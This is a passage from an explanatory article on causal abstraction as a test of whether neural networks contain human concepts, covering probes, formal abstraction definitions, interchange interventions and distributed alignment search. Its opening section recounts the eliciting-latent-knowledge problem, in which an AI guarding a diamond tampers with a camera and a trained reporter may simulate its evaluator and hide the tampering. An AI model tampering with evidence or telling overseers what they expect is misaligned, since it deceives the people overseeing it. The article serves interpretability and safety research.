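# Causal Abstraction as a Test of Whether a Neural Network Contains a Human Concept

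## The question of when something inside a network matches a human concept

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a more detailed one. It started as a theory about causal models in general, and researchers now use it to find out whether a neural network works in a way that a person could describe in familiar terms. A person describes a situation with a few concepts, such as whether two objects are the same, whether the subject of a sentence is plural, or whether a diamond is in a room. A network represents the same situation with thousands of unlabelled numbers. Roughly, under causal abstraction, a pattern in those numbers corresponds to one of the person's concepts if changing the pattern has the effects that the person would expect from changing the concept.

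*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates why the question matters for AI safety with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. A learned predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks plans whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some of those plans tamper with the camera. Since the predictor forecasts the doctored footage correctly, its internal computation must reflect the tampering somewhere, and the problem is to train the system to report it. Training it to answer questions on easy cases may fail, because two different procedures give the same answers there. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a "human simulator" computes what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ when the tampering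 is too clever for people to notice. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In a toy case the map is easy to write. The person has one variable for where the diamond is, the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, and a loop over the points finds the diamond and sets the person's variable. A real network comes with no such list of variables, and anyone who proposes a map for it needs a way to tell whether the map is right.

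Feedback on the system's answers cannot close this gap with certainty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a training strategy that does not discriminate between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates its evaluator. This can happen even if the evaluator never errs during training, so long as it errs in some situation outside training. That is a reason to look inside the network as well. The proof assumes that the developers and the AI system share the same variables, and Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean when a variable in the question maps to nothing in the system's model of the world. Recognising such a case first requires knowing what counts as mapping to something.

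### Hidden states and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, transforms the list using weights learned in training, and passes on the result. The last layer gives the output. Each number in a layer's list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list for one input is the layer's hidden state. In a language model, researchers usually take the hidden state at a particular word.

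A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space with *d* dimensions, so each input puts the network at some point in that space. A direction in the space corresponds to a weighted sum of the activations, which measures how far a hidden state lies along that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A neuron often takes part in several concepts, and a concept is often spread over many neurons, so a search for a single neuron that represents "plural" may fail in a network where some direction represents it well.

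### Causal models, interventions and a running example

A causal model is a set of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding the equation that would normally determine it, and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Interventions distinguish causes from correlates. For example, a falling barometer can precede a storm, but forcing its needle down does not cause rain.

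A small task from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, will serve as the running example. Psychologists have long used it to test relational reasoning. The input is a sequence of four items, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the correct answer is the truth value of

(*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*).

The answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does. Square, square, circle, circle gives "true", and so does square, triangle, circle, star. Square, square, circle, star gives "false", because the first pair matches and the second does not.

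An obvious causal model for this task has two intermediate variables, "first pair equal" and "second pair equal", and an output that checks whether they agree. On the input square, square, circle, star, "first pair equal" is true and "second pair equal" is false, so the output is false. Intervening to set "first pair equal" to false changes the output to true, even though the input still begins with two squares. The model thus gives predictions for situations that no ordinary input creates.

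Other causal models give the same answers on every input. A lookup table could list the label for each combination of four items and contain no variable for equality. Another model could compute whether the first pair is equal and compare *y* with *z* only in the final step. Testing a network on ordinary inputs therefore can't show which of these models it resembles. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network that solves the task perfectly and then asked whether it computes the two equalities as intermediate values, as people plausibly do.

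A network is itself a causal model, with its neurons as variables and its weights supplying the equations. Researchers can intervene on it freely, which is rarely possible with a brain. Whether the network has the concept "first pair equal" then depends on how two causal models relate. The network is the low-level model, with many neurons, and the high-level model, or algorithm, is a simple description with a few named variables.

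### What a probe can establish

A natural way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from hidden states. For the equality task, one would record the hidden state on many inputs, label each by whether the first two items match, and train the probe to predict the label. High accuracy on new inputs means that the hidden state contains information about whether the items match.

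A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but this would be no evidence that the pond represents the word. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a clearer example in a thought experiment. They add one neuron with no outgoing connections to a language model, and its activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe on that neuron would predict gender perfectly, even though the neuron cannot affect any output.

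A second problem is that the probe may compute the concept itself. In the equality task, the hidden state might hold only copies of *w* and *x*, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compare them and report whether they are equal with perfect accuracy.

Probes can still support the claim that a network contains certain knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying quality, cites work that found truth-related directions in hidden states without any labels, and takes this as a sign that relevant knowledge is often present before a model's outputs express it reliably. Mainstream philosophical theories set a higher bar for the claim that a network represents a feature. Millière and Buckner list three conditions: the activation pattern should carry information about the feature, it should influence behaviour in a way relevant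 to the task, and the system should be able to misrepresent the feature. Standard probing bears only on the first.

Evidence that a network uses the information it encodes has to come from interventions. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of the language model BERT to predict whether a word lies inside a relative clause. They then pushed the hidden state at a masked verb along the directions the probes had found, so that it wrongly encoded "inside" or "outside", and measured how often BERT got subject-verb agreement wrong. Linguistic theory predicts which push should raise the error rate and which should lower it, so a match is evidence that BERT uses the information.

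The prediction is important here. If researchers had only switched off some neurons and seen the error rate rise, they would have learned that the neurons matter for agreement, but very little about which concept, if any, the neurons stand for.

### The structural criterion

In causal abstraction, a part of the network corresponds to a concept if changing that part has the effects that the person's causal model predicts for changing the concept. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe this criterion in terms of two sides of a feature. The input side determines the feature's value on a given input, and the output side determines that value's effects. A probe examines only the input side, while the criterion requires both sides to belong to the same feature.

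Christiano and colleagues had reached a similar idea from a different starting point. They gave informal signs that a model "knows" something, without defining the term. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with a fact in the world, and that this correlation causes the model to have a lower loss (error on the training objective).

A network small enough to check by hand shows how demanding the criterion is. Geiger and colleagues constructed one that computes "P and Q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons, whose activations, with rounded weights, are

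h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is greater than zero. The output is correct on all four possible inputs. The person's causal model has one variable for "P is true", one for "Q is true", and an output that is true when both are.

A probe can read whether P is true from neuron 1, but the neuron does not satisfy the criterion for being the network's version of "P is true". Its activation h₁ is 0.94 or 0.60 when P is true and 0 or −0.34 when P is false, so a probe that checks whether h₁ exceeds 0.3 is always right. The intervention starts from the case where P is false and Q is true. There h₁ is −0.34, h₂ is 0.94, the sum is −1.2 and the output is "false". In the person's model, setting "P is true" by hand changes the output to "true". The matching change in the network is to give neuron 1 one of the two values it takes when P is true. Setting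 h₁ to 0.94 brings the sum to 0.08 and the output becomes "true", as predicted. Setting it to 0.60 brings the sum only to −0.26, and the output stays "false". The two values should have the same effect, since both are supposed to mean "P is true".

Along a direction tilted 20 degrees away from neuron 1, the hidden state's position is the weighted sum 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂. This sum equals 1 whenever P is true and 0 whenever P is false, whatever the value of Q. In the same starting case, moving the hidden state along this direction until the sum rises from 0 to 1 gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the output becomes "true". The same kind of change also gives the predicted output for each of the other three inputs. The network therefore contains a counterpart of "P is true", spread across both neurons.

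The criterion also fits the condition about misrepresentation. After the intervention, the hidden state encodes "P is true" although P is false, and the network gives the output that would be correct if P were true. An error that a researcher forces on a network is perhaps weaker evidence than one that arises in normal operation, but it still shows that the output follows the internal state rather than the facts.

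### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion requires a high-level model, a map from parts of the network to that model's variables, and a set of interventions on which the network and the model must agree. With the same high-level model for the "and" network, neuron 1 failed and the tilted direction passed, so the result depended on the map. It also depended on the interventions, since neuron 1 would have passed if the only test had been to set it to 0.94. To illustrate what an intervention is, Geiger and colleagues set the same neuron to 1.34, which also turns the output to "true", although no input to the network gives the neuron that value.

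Some disputes concern the high-level model. Several algorithms can fit the same network, for example, so a good fit for one does not rule out the others. Most disputes, however, concern the map and the interventions.

The dispute over the map comes from uncertainty about how networks encode information. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) distinguish three hypotheses. Under the privileged bases hypothesis, individual neurons carry the concepts, so a map only needs to sort neurons into groups. Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts lie in directions, or in flat subspaces spanned by several directions, as in the "and" network. Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, a concept may lie in a curved or otherwise complicated region, so a map needs far more freedom to find it. That freedom carries the same risk as a powerful probe,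 and they prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. Neuroscientists who fit linear maps from brain recordings to computational models have a similar dispute, with some considering arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others considering them needlessly restrictive.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the dispute over linear maps to the question of which interventions on the low-level system may count as evidence that it implements a computation. A strict answer allows setting any neuron to any value, including values that never occur in normal running, so a network may fail the test because of its behaviour in states it would never reach. A lenient answer allows only values that the network itself produces on some input. This test is easier to run and easier to defend as relevant to what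 the network actually does, but it checks the match in fewer places, which leaves more room for a map that agrees with the high-level model by accident.

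## The formal definitions of causal abstraction

The formal theory of causal abstraction gives the conditions that a map between two causal models and a choice of interventions must jointly meet for the simpler model to count as a description of the detailed one. Much of it comes from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), which starts from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017. Beckers and Halpern found pairs of models that satisfied this definition although neither was a sensible description of the other, so they tightened it step by step to exclude such pairs. The theory covers causal models of any kind, and its standard examples are elections and physical systems.

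### Two models of a vote

One of these examples is a vote by 99 people on a proposition. The low-level model has a variable for each ballot, *X*₁ to *X*₉₉, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. It also has a variable *T* for the total number of yes votes, and two variables for whether the campaign runs each of its two advertisements. The high-level model keeps the advertisement variables but replaces the ballots with three totals, *G*₁, *G*₂ and *G*₃, for groups of 33 voters each. Beckers and Halpern suggest older, wealthy voters for the first group, "soccer moms" for the second and young singles for the third. The high-level model also replaces *T* with a variable for whether the proposition wins, which takes at least 50 yes votes.

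A causal model also has background variables, whose values come from outside the model. Here they determine how each person would respond to the advertisements. A context, written *u*, assigns values to all the background variables, and a state assigns values to all the other variables. The equations give one state for each context and intervention. If *L* is the low-level model and *H* is the high-level one, *L*(*u*, *i*) is the low-level state in context *u* after intervention *i*.

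The state map τ takes each low-level state to a high-level state. In the vote, it adds up the ballots in each group and checks whether *T* is at least 50. Suppose the group totals are 20, 18 and 10, so the proposition has 48 votes and loses. Now suppose someone sets the 33 ballots in the third group so that exactly 13 are yes. In the low-level model, the total becomes 51 and the proposition wins. Setting *G*₃ to 13 in the high-level model gives the same total and outcome. This holds for all of the roughly 573 million ways to choose which 13 people vote yes.

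Setting one ballot in the third group to yes raises *G*₃ from 10 to 11 if the voter would have voted no, and leaves it at 10 otherwise. The high-level state doesn't record how that person would have voted, so no single setting of *G*₃ has the same effect in both cases. Each model therefore comes with a set of allowed interventions, and the two models only have to agree on those.

### Exact and uniform transformation

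The definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, as Beckers and Halpern restate it, adds a probability distribution over the contexts of each model. This gives a distribution over states after any intervention, *P*(*i*) for the low-level model and *Q*(*j*) for the high-level model. It also adds an intervention map, ω, which assigns a high-level intervention to each allowed low-level one. The map must reach every allowed high-level intervention, and if one low-level intervention extends another, their high-level counterparts must stand in the same relation. *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if, for every allowed low-level intervention *i*,

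τ(*P*(*i*)) = *Q*(ω(*i*)).

The left side is the distribution over high-level states obtained by intervening in the low-level model and translating the resulting states upwards. The right side is the distribution obtained by translating the intervention upwards and carrying it out in the high-level model. The two distributions must be equal. The vote example satisfies this condition if the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements and ω leaves those interventions unchanged.

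The condition is too easy to satisfy when there are few interventions or few contexts. For example, a model of the vote and an unrelated model of the weather can each be an exact transformation of the other. Suppose the only intervention allowed is the empty one, which leaves a model alone, and each model has a single context with probability 1, so it is always in one particular state. If τ maps every state of the vote model to the state the weather model is always in, both sides of the equation put probability 1 on that state. The same construction works in the other direction.

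Beckers and Halpern respond by requiring a match for every distribution over low-level contexts, where the high-level distribution may depend on the low-level one. They call this a uniform transformation. They also show that, at least for countably many allowed interventions, it amounts to a condition without any probabilities. There must be a map κ from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that, for every context *u* and allowed intervention *i*,

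τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)) = *H*(κ(*u*), ω(*i*)).

Suppose that a lamp in the low-level model is on exactly when a switch is on, while the lamp in the high-level model is always off. If the switch has zero probability of being on and nobody intervenes, the two models match exactly. But they are not related by a uniform transformation that leaves states unchanged, because no high-level context produces the state in which both the switch and the lamp are on.

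Beckers and Halpern write that the two unrelated models also fail this stricter condition, which appears to be a slip. The map in their example sends everything to one high-level state, so a κ that always picks the context producing that state satisfies the equation. A later requirement on τ excludes the pair.

### How the state map fixes the intervention map

A uniform transformation still leaves the choice of ω free, and a badly chosen ω can hide a causal difference. Suppose that in one model a switch controls a lamp, and in another the lamp has a separate cause and the switch does nothing. The only interventions allowed are setting the switch in the first model and setting both the switch and the lamp to the same value in the second. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω pair setting the switch to a value in the first model with setting both to that value in the second. Paired interventions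 then produce the same state. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, although the switch controls the lamp in only one of them.

The remedy is to derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention sets some variables to chosen values, and applying τ to every low-level state with those values gives a set of high-level states. If these are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then ω maps the low-level intervention to the high-level intervention that sets those variables to those values. At most one high-level intervention can meet this condition, and if none does, ω is undefined for that low-level intervention.

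In the switch example, τ leaves every state unchanged, so setting the switch in one model must correspond to setting only the switch in the other. These interventions lead to different states, so the models no longer wrongly count as matching. In the vote, fixing every ballot in the third group so that 13 are yes leaves exactly the states in which *G*₃ is 13, so the counterpart is "set *G*₃ to 13". Fixing a single ballot to yes leaves the states in which *G*₃ is anything from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention corresponds to that set, because setting *G*₃ allows only one value and leaving it alone also allows 0.

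In another counterexample, the high-level model contains too much. Suppose we add to any model a variable on which all the others depend. When the new variable is 1, the old equations hold, and when it is 0, the other variables behave in some arbitrary way. Suppose also that τ copies each state of the original model and sets the new variable to 1. The enlarged model is then a uniform transformation of the original, although its behavior when the new variable is 0 has no basis in the original. To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern require that τ map at least one low-level state to every high-level state.

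With these changes, *H* is an abstraction of *L* under τ if three conditions hold. First, the map τ reaches every high-level state. Second, there is a context map κ that reaches every high-level context and satisfies the equation for uniform transformations, with ω now derived from τ. Third, the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones. The first condition also excludes the vote and the weather, since the map between them reaches only one high-level state.

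### Strong and constructive abstraction

Even with ω fixed, the user can make an abstraction hold by leaving out of the allowed set any interventions that would break it. Strong abstraction removes this choice. It requires the two models to agree on every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every possible high-level intervention to be the counterpart of some low-level one.

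Some sensible descriptions fail this condition. Beckers and Halpern consider an object with a velocity *v*, a height *h* and a mass *m*, and a high-level model whose only variables are the object's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², and its potential energy, 9.81*mh*. Fixing the mass at any positive value leaves every pair of energies possible, since velocity and height can still vary. Under the rule for deriving ω, setting the mass therefore corresponds to no intervention on the high-level model. But if velocity and height stay the same, doubling the mass doubles both energies. The energy model is an abstraction if the only allowed interventions are to leave the object alone or to set all three quantities at once.

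A description can also fail because its variables constrain each other. Suppose a high-level model of a 100-by-100 grid records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so if the upper half has 4,000 black pixels, the left half has at least 1,500. No low-level intervention can set the upper count to 4,000 and the left count to 1,000. Human concepts often overlap in this way, so a faithful description in human terms may not be a strong abstraction.

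A different problem arises when high-level variables depend on the same low-level variable. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be independent variables with values 0 and 1, and let the high-level variables be "*x*₁ or *x*₃" and "*x*₂ or *x*₃". Setting *x*₃ to 0 leaves all four high-level states possible, so it counts as doing nothing at the high level. But if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 0 and *x*₃ is 1, setting *x*₃ to 0 changes both high-level variables from 1 to 0.

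A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction that avoids such overlaps. Its low-level variables fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty remainder that the high-level model ignores. The value of each high-level variable depends only on its own group. The vote is a constructive abstraction once all the interventions with counterparts are allowed. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most useful notion in practice. They conjectured, but did not prove, that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from minor technical conditions.

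*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that building a constructive abstraction takes at most three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. In the vote, merging the 33 ballots of a group gives a single variable with about 8.6 billion values, one for each possible combination of ballots. Merging the values that have the same number of yes votes reduces these to the 34 possible totals.

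### Approximate abstraction

In science, a high-level causal model rarely matches a low-level one exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the example of El Niño, a recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues had earlier taken wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of locations and learned a high-level model with one variable for wind and one for temperature. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The model's predictions were informative but not perfect.

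To measure the imperfection, Beckers and colleagues compare the two sides of the equation for abstraction,

τ(*L*(*u*, *i*)) and *H*(κ(*u*), ω(*i*)),

using a distance between high-level states. They take the largest distance over all contexts and allowed interventions, with κ chosen to make it as small as possible. *H* is an α-approximate abstraction if this distance is at most α, and with α equal to 0 the definition is the exact one again. The distance function is up to the user. Someone who only cares about who wins the vote, for example, can give the group totals no weight.

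The worst case may be too strict a standard. An instruction to heat a room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit can be carried out in many ways at the low level, including by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70. Nobody means that, and a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do it. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an expected distance, which weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be the way the high-level one is carried out.

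Geiger and colleagues' more general definition leaves three choices open: a measure of similarity between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the results. One of their examples compares a model that adds two whole numbers with a coarser model that adds only multiples of 10. Rounding each number down to a multiple of 10 before adding gives a result 10 below the rounded true sum when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and the same result otherwise. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, the error occurs 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5. The worst-case error is 10, however rarely it occurs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the usual score in experiments on networks, is also an average, with each intervention scored 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

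### Changing coordinates first

Constructive abstraction needs a separate group of low-level variables for each concept, and in a neural network the natural low-level variables are neurons. In the "and" network, "P is true" was spread across both neurons, so the neurons can't be divided that way. Geiger and colleagues regard this as the main shortcoming of the earlier theory when applied to neural networks.

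An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, so it can't change one quantity stored in a neuron and leave another intact. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow operations that build the new equation from the old one. For example, an operation can set only the tens digit of a number to 9, which changes 47 to 97.

These operations behave like ordinary interventions if they have two properties. Their order must not matter when they target different things, and when two target the same thing, the later one must override the earlier. Fixing digits has both properties, so one can treat the digits as separate variables. An operation that flips a value between 0 and 1 lacks the second property, since doing it twice restores the original value.

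An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses the states of the low-level model *L* in new coordinates. It yields operations with both properties. An intervention on a new coordinate translates the state into the new coordinates, sets the chosen one and translates back. Geiger and colleagues prove that the model rewritten in the new coordinates is always an exact transformation of *L*. *H* is a distributed abstraction of *L* if it is a constructive abstraction of the rewritten model.

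In the "and" network, the new coordinates are the weighted sum that tracked P and its counterpart for Q,

*g*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ and *g*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂.

The coordinates *g*₁ and *g*₂ equal *p* and *q*, so each concept now has its own coordinate. The output is "true" when 1.28*g*₁ + 0.60*g*₂ is greater than 1.8.

### Input-restricted interventions

The rewritten "and" network still isn't a constructive abstraction in the original sense, because *g*₁ can take any real value and Beckers and Halpern require the state map to cover them all. The value 1.5, for example, can't be mapped to either truth value of P. If it maps to "P is true", the output should be "false" when *g*₂ is 0, but the sum is 1.92 and the output is "true". If it maps to "P is false", the output should be "false" when *g*₂ is 1, but the sum is 2.52 and the output is again "true".

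No input to the network gives *g*₁ the value 1.5. Geiger and colleagues allow the state map to be undefined for some values, and they describe a way to build it using only values the network produces. The user specifies which parts of the low-level model correspond to which high-level variables and how the inputs correspond. Running both models determines the rest of the map. If an input gives a group of neurons certain values, the map sends those values to the high-level variable's value on the same input. If two inputs give the group identical values but the high-level variable differs between them, the construction fails and no abstraction holds for that grouping.

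This map is used with interchange interventions, which run the low-level model on a source input, record the values of a group, and insert them into a run on a base input. The high-level model undergoes the corresponding swap, and the outputs should agree. Several groups can receive values from different source inputs, and a recursive version also allows values recorded during an earlier swap. All of these interventions are input-restricted, since every value comes from the model's own operation.

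This restriction can make an exhaustive check possible. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the equality task, with four neurons in its first hidden layer for each pair of items. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs. A swap that changes one of the two equalities needs a base input and a source input, which gives 6,561 combinations. Changing both needs a base and two sources, which gives 531,441. The network and the high-level model agree on all of them. A trained network doesn't come with labelled groups of neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to search for suitable coordinates.

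Restricting the interventions weakens the result. For the "and" network, the match covers only coordinate values of 0 and 1, so it may fail at other values, such as 1.5. Lorenz and Tull (2026) prove in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that agreement on interchange interventions is equivalent to constructive abstraction limited to the values the low-level model produces when run on its inputs.

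Lorenz and Tull also restate the other definitions in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. Exact transformation, constructive abstraction and several related notions all require that applying the map and then the high-level operation gives the same result as applying the low-level operation and then the map. Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways to match operations across the levels. The upward way starts from a particular low-level intervention, such as one way of filling in 33 ballots, and looks for its high-level counterpart. The downward way starts from a high-level operation, such as setting *G*₃ to some value, and names the low-level variables to set. They argue that constructive abstraction is more fundamentally a downward relation, since one can state it without listing particular values.

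Lorenz and Tull also formally define distributed abstraction, which they say earlier work had used only implicitly. It is a chain with the original model at the bottom, the rewritten model in the middle and the high-level model at the top. When the upper link is a constructive abstraction, every high-level intervention still has a counterpart in the original model, though that counterpart usually changes many neurons at once.

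Lorenz and Tull add a stricter condition, mechanism-level abstraction, under which each equation in the high-level model must match a particular part of the low-level model. The vote meets it because the equations for the 33 ballots, followed by a count, compute the same total as the single equation for the group. For the equality task, it would require identifying the parts of the network that compute "first pair equal" from *w* and *x*, as well as where the result appears. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples meet this condition.

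### What the definitions guarantee and what they leave to the user

If an abstraction holds, the high-level model correctly predicts the effect of every allowed intervention in every context. Someone who wants to know what would happen if *G*₃ were 13 can use the high-level model and ignore the ballots. The guarantee also holds across a chain of models. Beckers and Halpern prove that composing two uniform transformations gives another uniform transformation, and the same is true of exact transformations.

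The definitions do not determine which high-level variables to use. Suppose the voters were divided into the three groups by surname instead of by age and family situation. Each total would still depend only on its own 33 ballots, so the result would be a constructive abstraction by the same argument. The definition guarantees that *G*₂ behaves like the total for a certain 33 people, but the modeller has to know independently that these people are soccer moms. The label "first pair equal" has better support, because the high-level equation relates it to the items in the input.

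The user also chooses the alignment map. The definition of distributed abstraction requires this map to be invertible but doesn't limit its complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues use this freedom to prove that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Lorenz and Tull observe that there is no consensus about which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

The choice of interventions determines how demanding the test is. The lamp and the switch matched under one pair of allowed interventions but not under another, and the energy model is an abstraction only if nobody sets the mass alone. For a network, the test is weakest when the source input is always the same as the base input. An interchange intervention then changes nothing, and Geiger and colleagues note that IIA reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy.

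## Interchange experiments on trained networks

### One interchange by hand

An interchange intervention on the equality task needs two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is circle, circle, triangle, square. Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Suppose the source is triangle, square, star, star. Its first pair doesn't match and its second does, so the answer is again "false". In the high-level model, copying "first pair equal" from the source to the base changes that variable from true to false. "Second pair equal" is already false in the base, so the two variables now agree and the answer becomes "true".

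The researcher copies the part of the network's hidden state that supposedly represents "first pair equal" from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network then answers "true", although it answers "false" to both inputs without the intervention.

This is a stronger test than comparing answers on ordinary inputs, which every model that solves the task passes, including the lookup table. The predicted answer after copying is "true". If the copied part has no effect on the output, the answer stays "false". If it holds the network's final answer, the output becomes the source's answer, which is also "false".

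A single swap can't settle what the copied part of the network carries. The table shows how the network would answer under different possibilities, assuming the rest of it works correctly. Both columns use the same base. For the source triangle, triangle, star, star, the high-level model predicts "false", because the first pair matches in both inputs and the swap changes nothing.

| What the copied part carries | Source: triangle, square, star, star | Source: triangle, triangle, star, star |
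|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | false | false |
| The final answer | false | true |
| The first item | true | true |
| Both items of the first pair | true | false |
| Whether the first pair matches | true | false |
| *Prediction of the high-level model* | *true* | *false* |

The first three rows each fail in at least one column. The rows for "both items" and "whether the first pair matches" agree with the prediction for any choice of base and source, because copying both items also copies whether they match. Even replacing the first two items of the base input with those of the source has the predicted effect in any network that solves the task. Successful swaps therefore show that the copied part determines whether the first pair matches, but the network may not have compared the items yet.

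### Interchange intervention accuracy

A trained network rarely gives the predicted answer after every swap, so researchers report the IIA, the share of base and source pairs for which it does. The chance level depends on the task. Suppose that in the equality task each pair of items matches half the time, independently of the other pair. Swapping "first pair equal" then changes its value, and therefore the correct answer, in half of the cases. A network on which the swap has no effect is right in the other half and scores 50%, as does a network that gives the source's answer or one that guesses. If the task is instead to add three whole numbers between 1 and 10, and the swap replaces the first, the replacement equals the original only one time in ten, so a network on which the swap has no effect scores 10%. An IIA of 50% is therefore no better than chance in the first task but well above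 it in the second.

The choice of pairs also affects the score, since including many pairs in which the swap shouldn't change the answer raises the score of a part that does nothing. Causal scrubbing, a related test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, includes a rule for choosing the swaps. Researchers start with a hypothesis about which feature of the input each part of the network depends on. They then replace each part's activations with those from a random input that has the same value of that feature. Parts that are supposed to be irrelevant receive activations from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. For "first pair equal", the base above could receive values from any input that begins with a matching pair, and the answer should stay the same. Causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same where the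 hypothesis predicts no change, while interchange interventions also check that it changes in the predicted way. Geiger and colleagues count causal scrubbing among the methods that the theory of causal abstraction can describe.

### Searching layer by layer

Early experiments treated all the neurons at one layer and one word as a single group. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed writing down a high-level model, listing the places in the network where its variable might sit, and running interchange interventions at each place. Its example is a network that adds three numbers and may add the first two before the third. If so, copying the first sum from a run on the source 4, 5, 6 into a run on the base 1, 2, 3 should make the network output 9 + 3 = 12.

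Their real test case was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates with quantifiers, negations and adjectives, such as "every baker eats no bread" paired with "no angry baker eats no bread", which is a contradiction. One can solve such pairs by working up a tree, comparing aligned words first, then phrases, then whole sentences. After further training on this data, BERT got 88% of a hard test set right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The researchers asked whether BERT succeeded because it had learned something like this procedure.

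Each high-level model had one intermediate variable, the relation between two aligned phrases, such as the two object noun phrases "odd idea" and "idea". For each variable, the researchers tested dozens of places in the network. They ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly. They reported the largest set of examples in which every pair passed in both directions, rather than IIA. The set also had to include at least one swap that should change the answer.

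For the relation between object noun phrases, the largest set in BERT contained 38.3% of the 1,000 examples, when the variable was placed in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. The largest sets for the twelve other variables contained between 5.5% and 21.4%. In the LSTM, no variable's largest set exceeded 2.5%. Probes detected the noun-phrase relation at nearly every place in BERT that the researchers tried, but the swaps succeeded at only a few.

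The result only partly supports the tree hypothesis. On the other 617 examples, the high-level model fails at least some of the swaps. The test also did not clearly distinguish the hypothesis from similar ones. When the researchers added an irrelevant word, the noun in the first sentence's subject, to the variable, the largest set still had 372 examples.

### Distributed alignment search

A search over whole hidden vectors misses any concept that shares its neurons with other information. A search over smaller groups of neurons soon becomes too large. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and Geiger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing them all would take about 19 years. Such a search would also miss a concept that lies along a tilted direction, as in the "and" network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids both problems by learning the directions,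 and it took about eight minutes on the same task.

A swap in DAS rotates both hidden states into new coordinates, replaces a block of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back. If **b** and **s** are the hidden states on the base and source inputs, the new hidden state is

**b**′ = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *M*)*R***b** + *M**R***s**].

Here *R* is the rotation, *I* leaves a vector unchanged, and *M* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The later layers then run on **b**′ as usual. In the "and" network, the right *R* rotates by 20 degrees, which puts "P is true" in the first coordinate, and *k* = 1.

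Gradient descent finds *R*. For each base and source, the high-level model gives the correct answer after the swap, *y*(*b*, *s*). The network, after the swap with the current *R*, gives this answer some probability *p*. The loss adds up the mismatch over the training pairs:

loss(*R*) = −Σ log *p*(*y*(*b*, *s*)).

The loss is zero when the network gives the predicted answer probability 1 after every swap, and it grows as the probability of other answers rises. Training changes only *R*, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed.

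Before training, researchers must choose the high-level model, the layer and (in a language model) the word at which to intervene, the number of coordinates for each variable, and how to draw pairs. A low score can therefore mean that the hypothesis is wrong, that the concept sits at another layer, or that it needs more coordinates. In practice, researchers repeat the training for several layers and numbers of coordinates.

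### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the equality task. They represented each item by a random vector and trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons. The networks answered perfectly on items not seen in training. For each high-level model, the researchers trained DAS on 640,000 examples of swaps.

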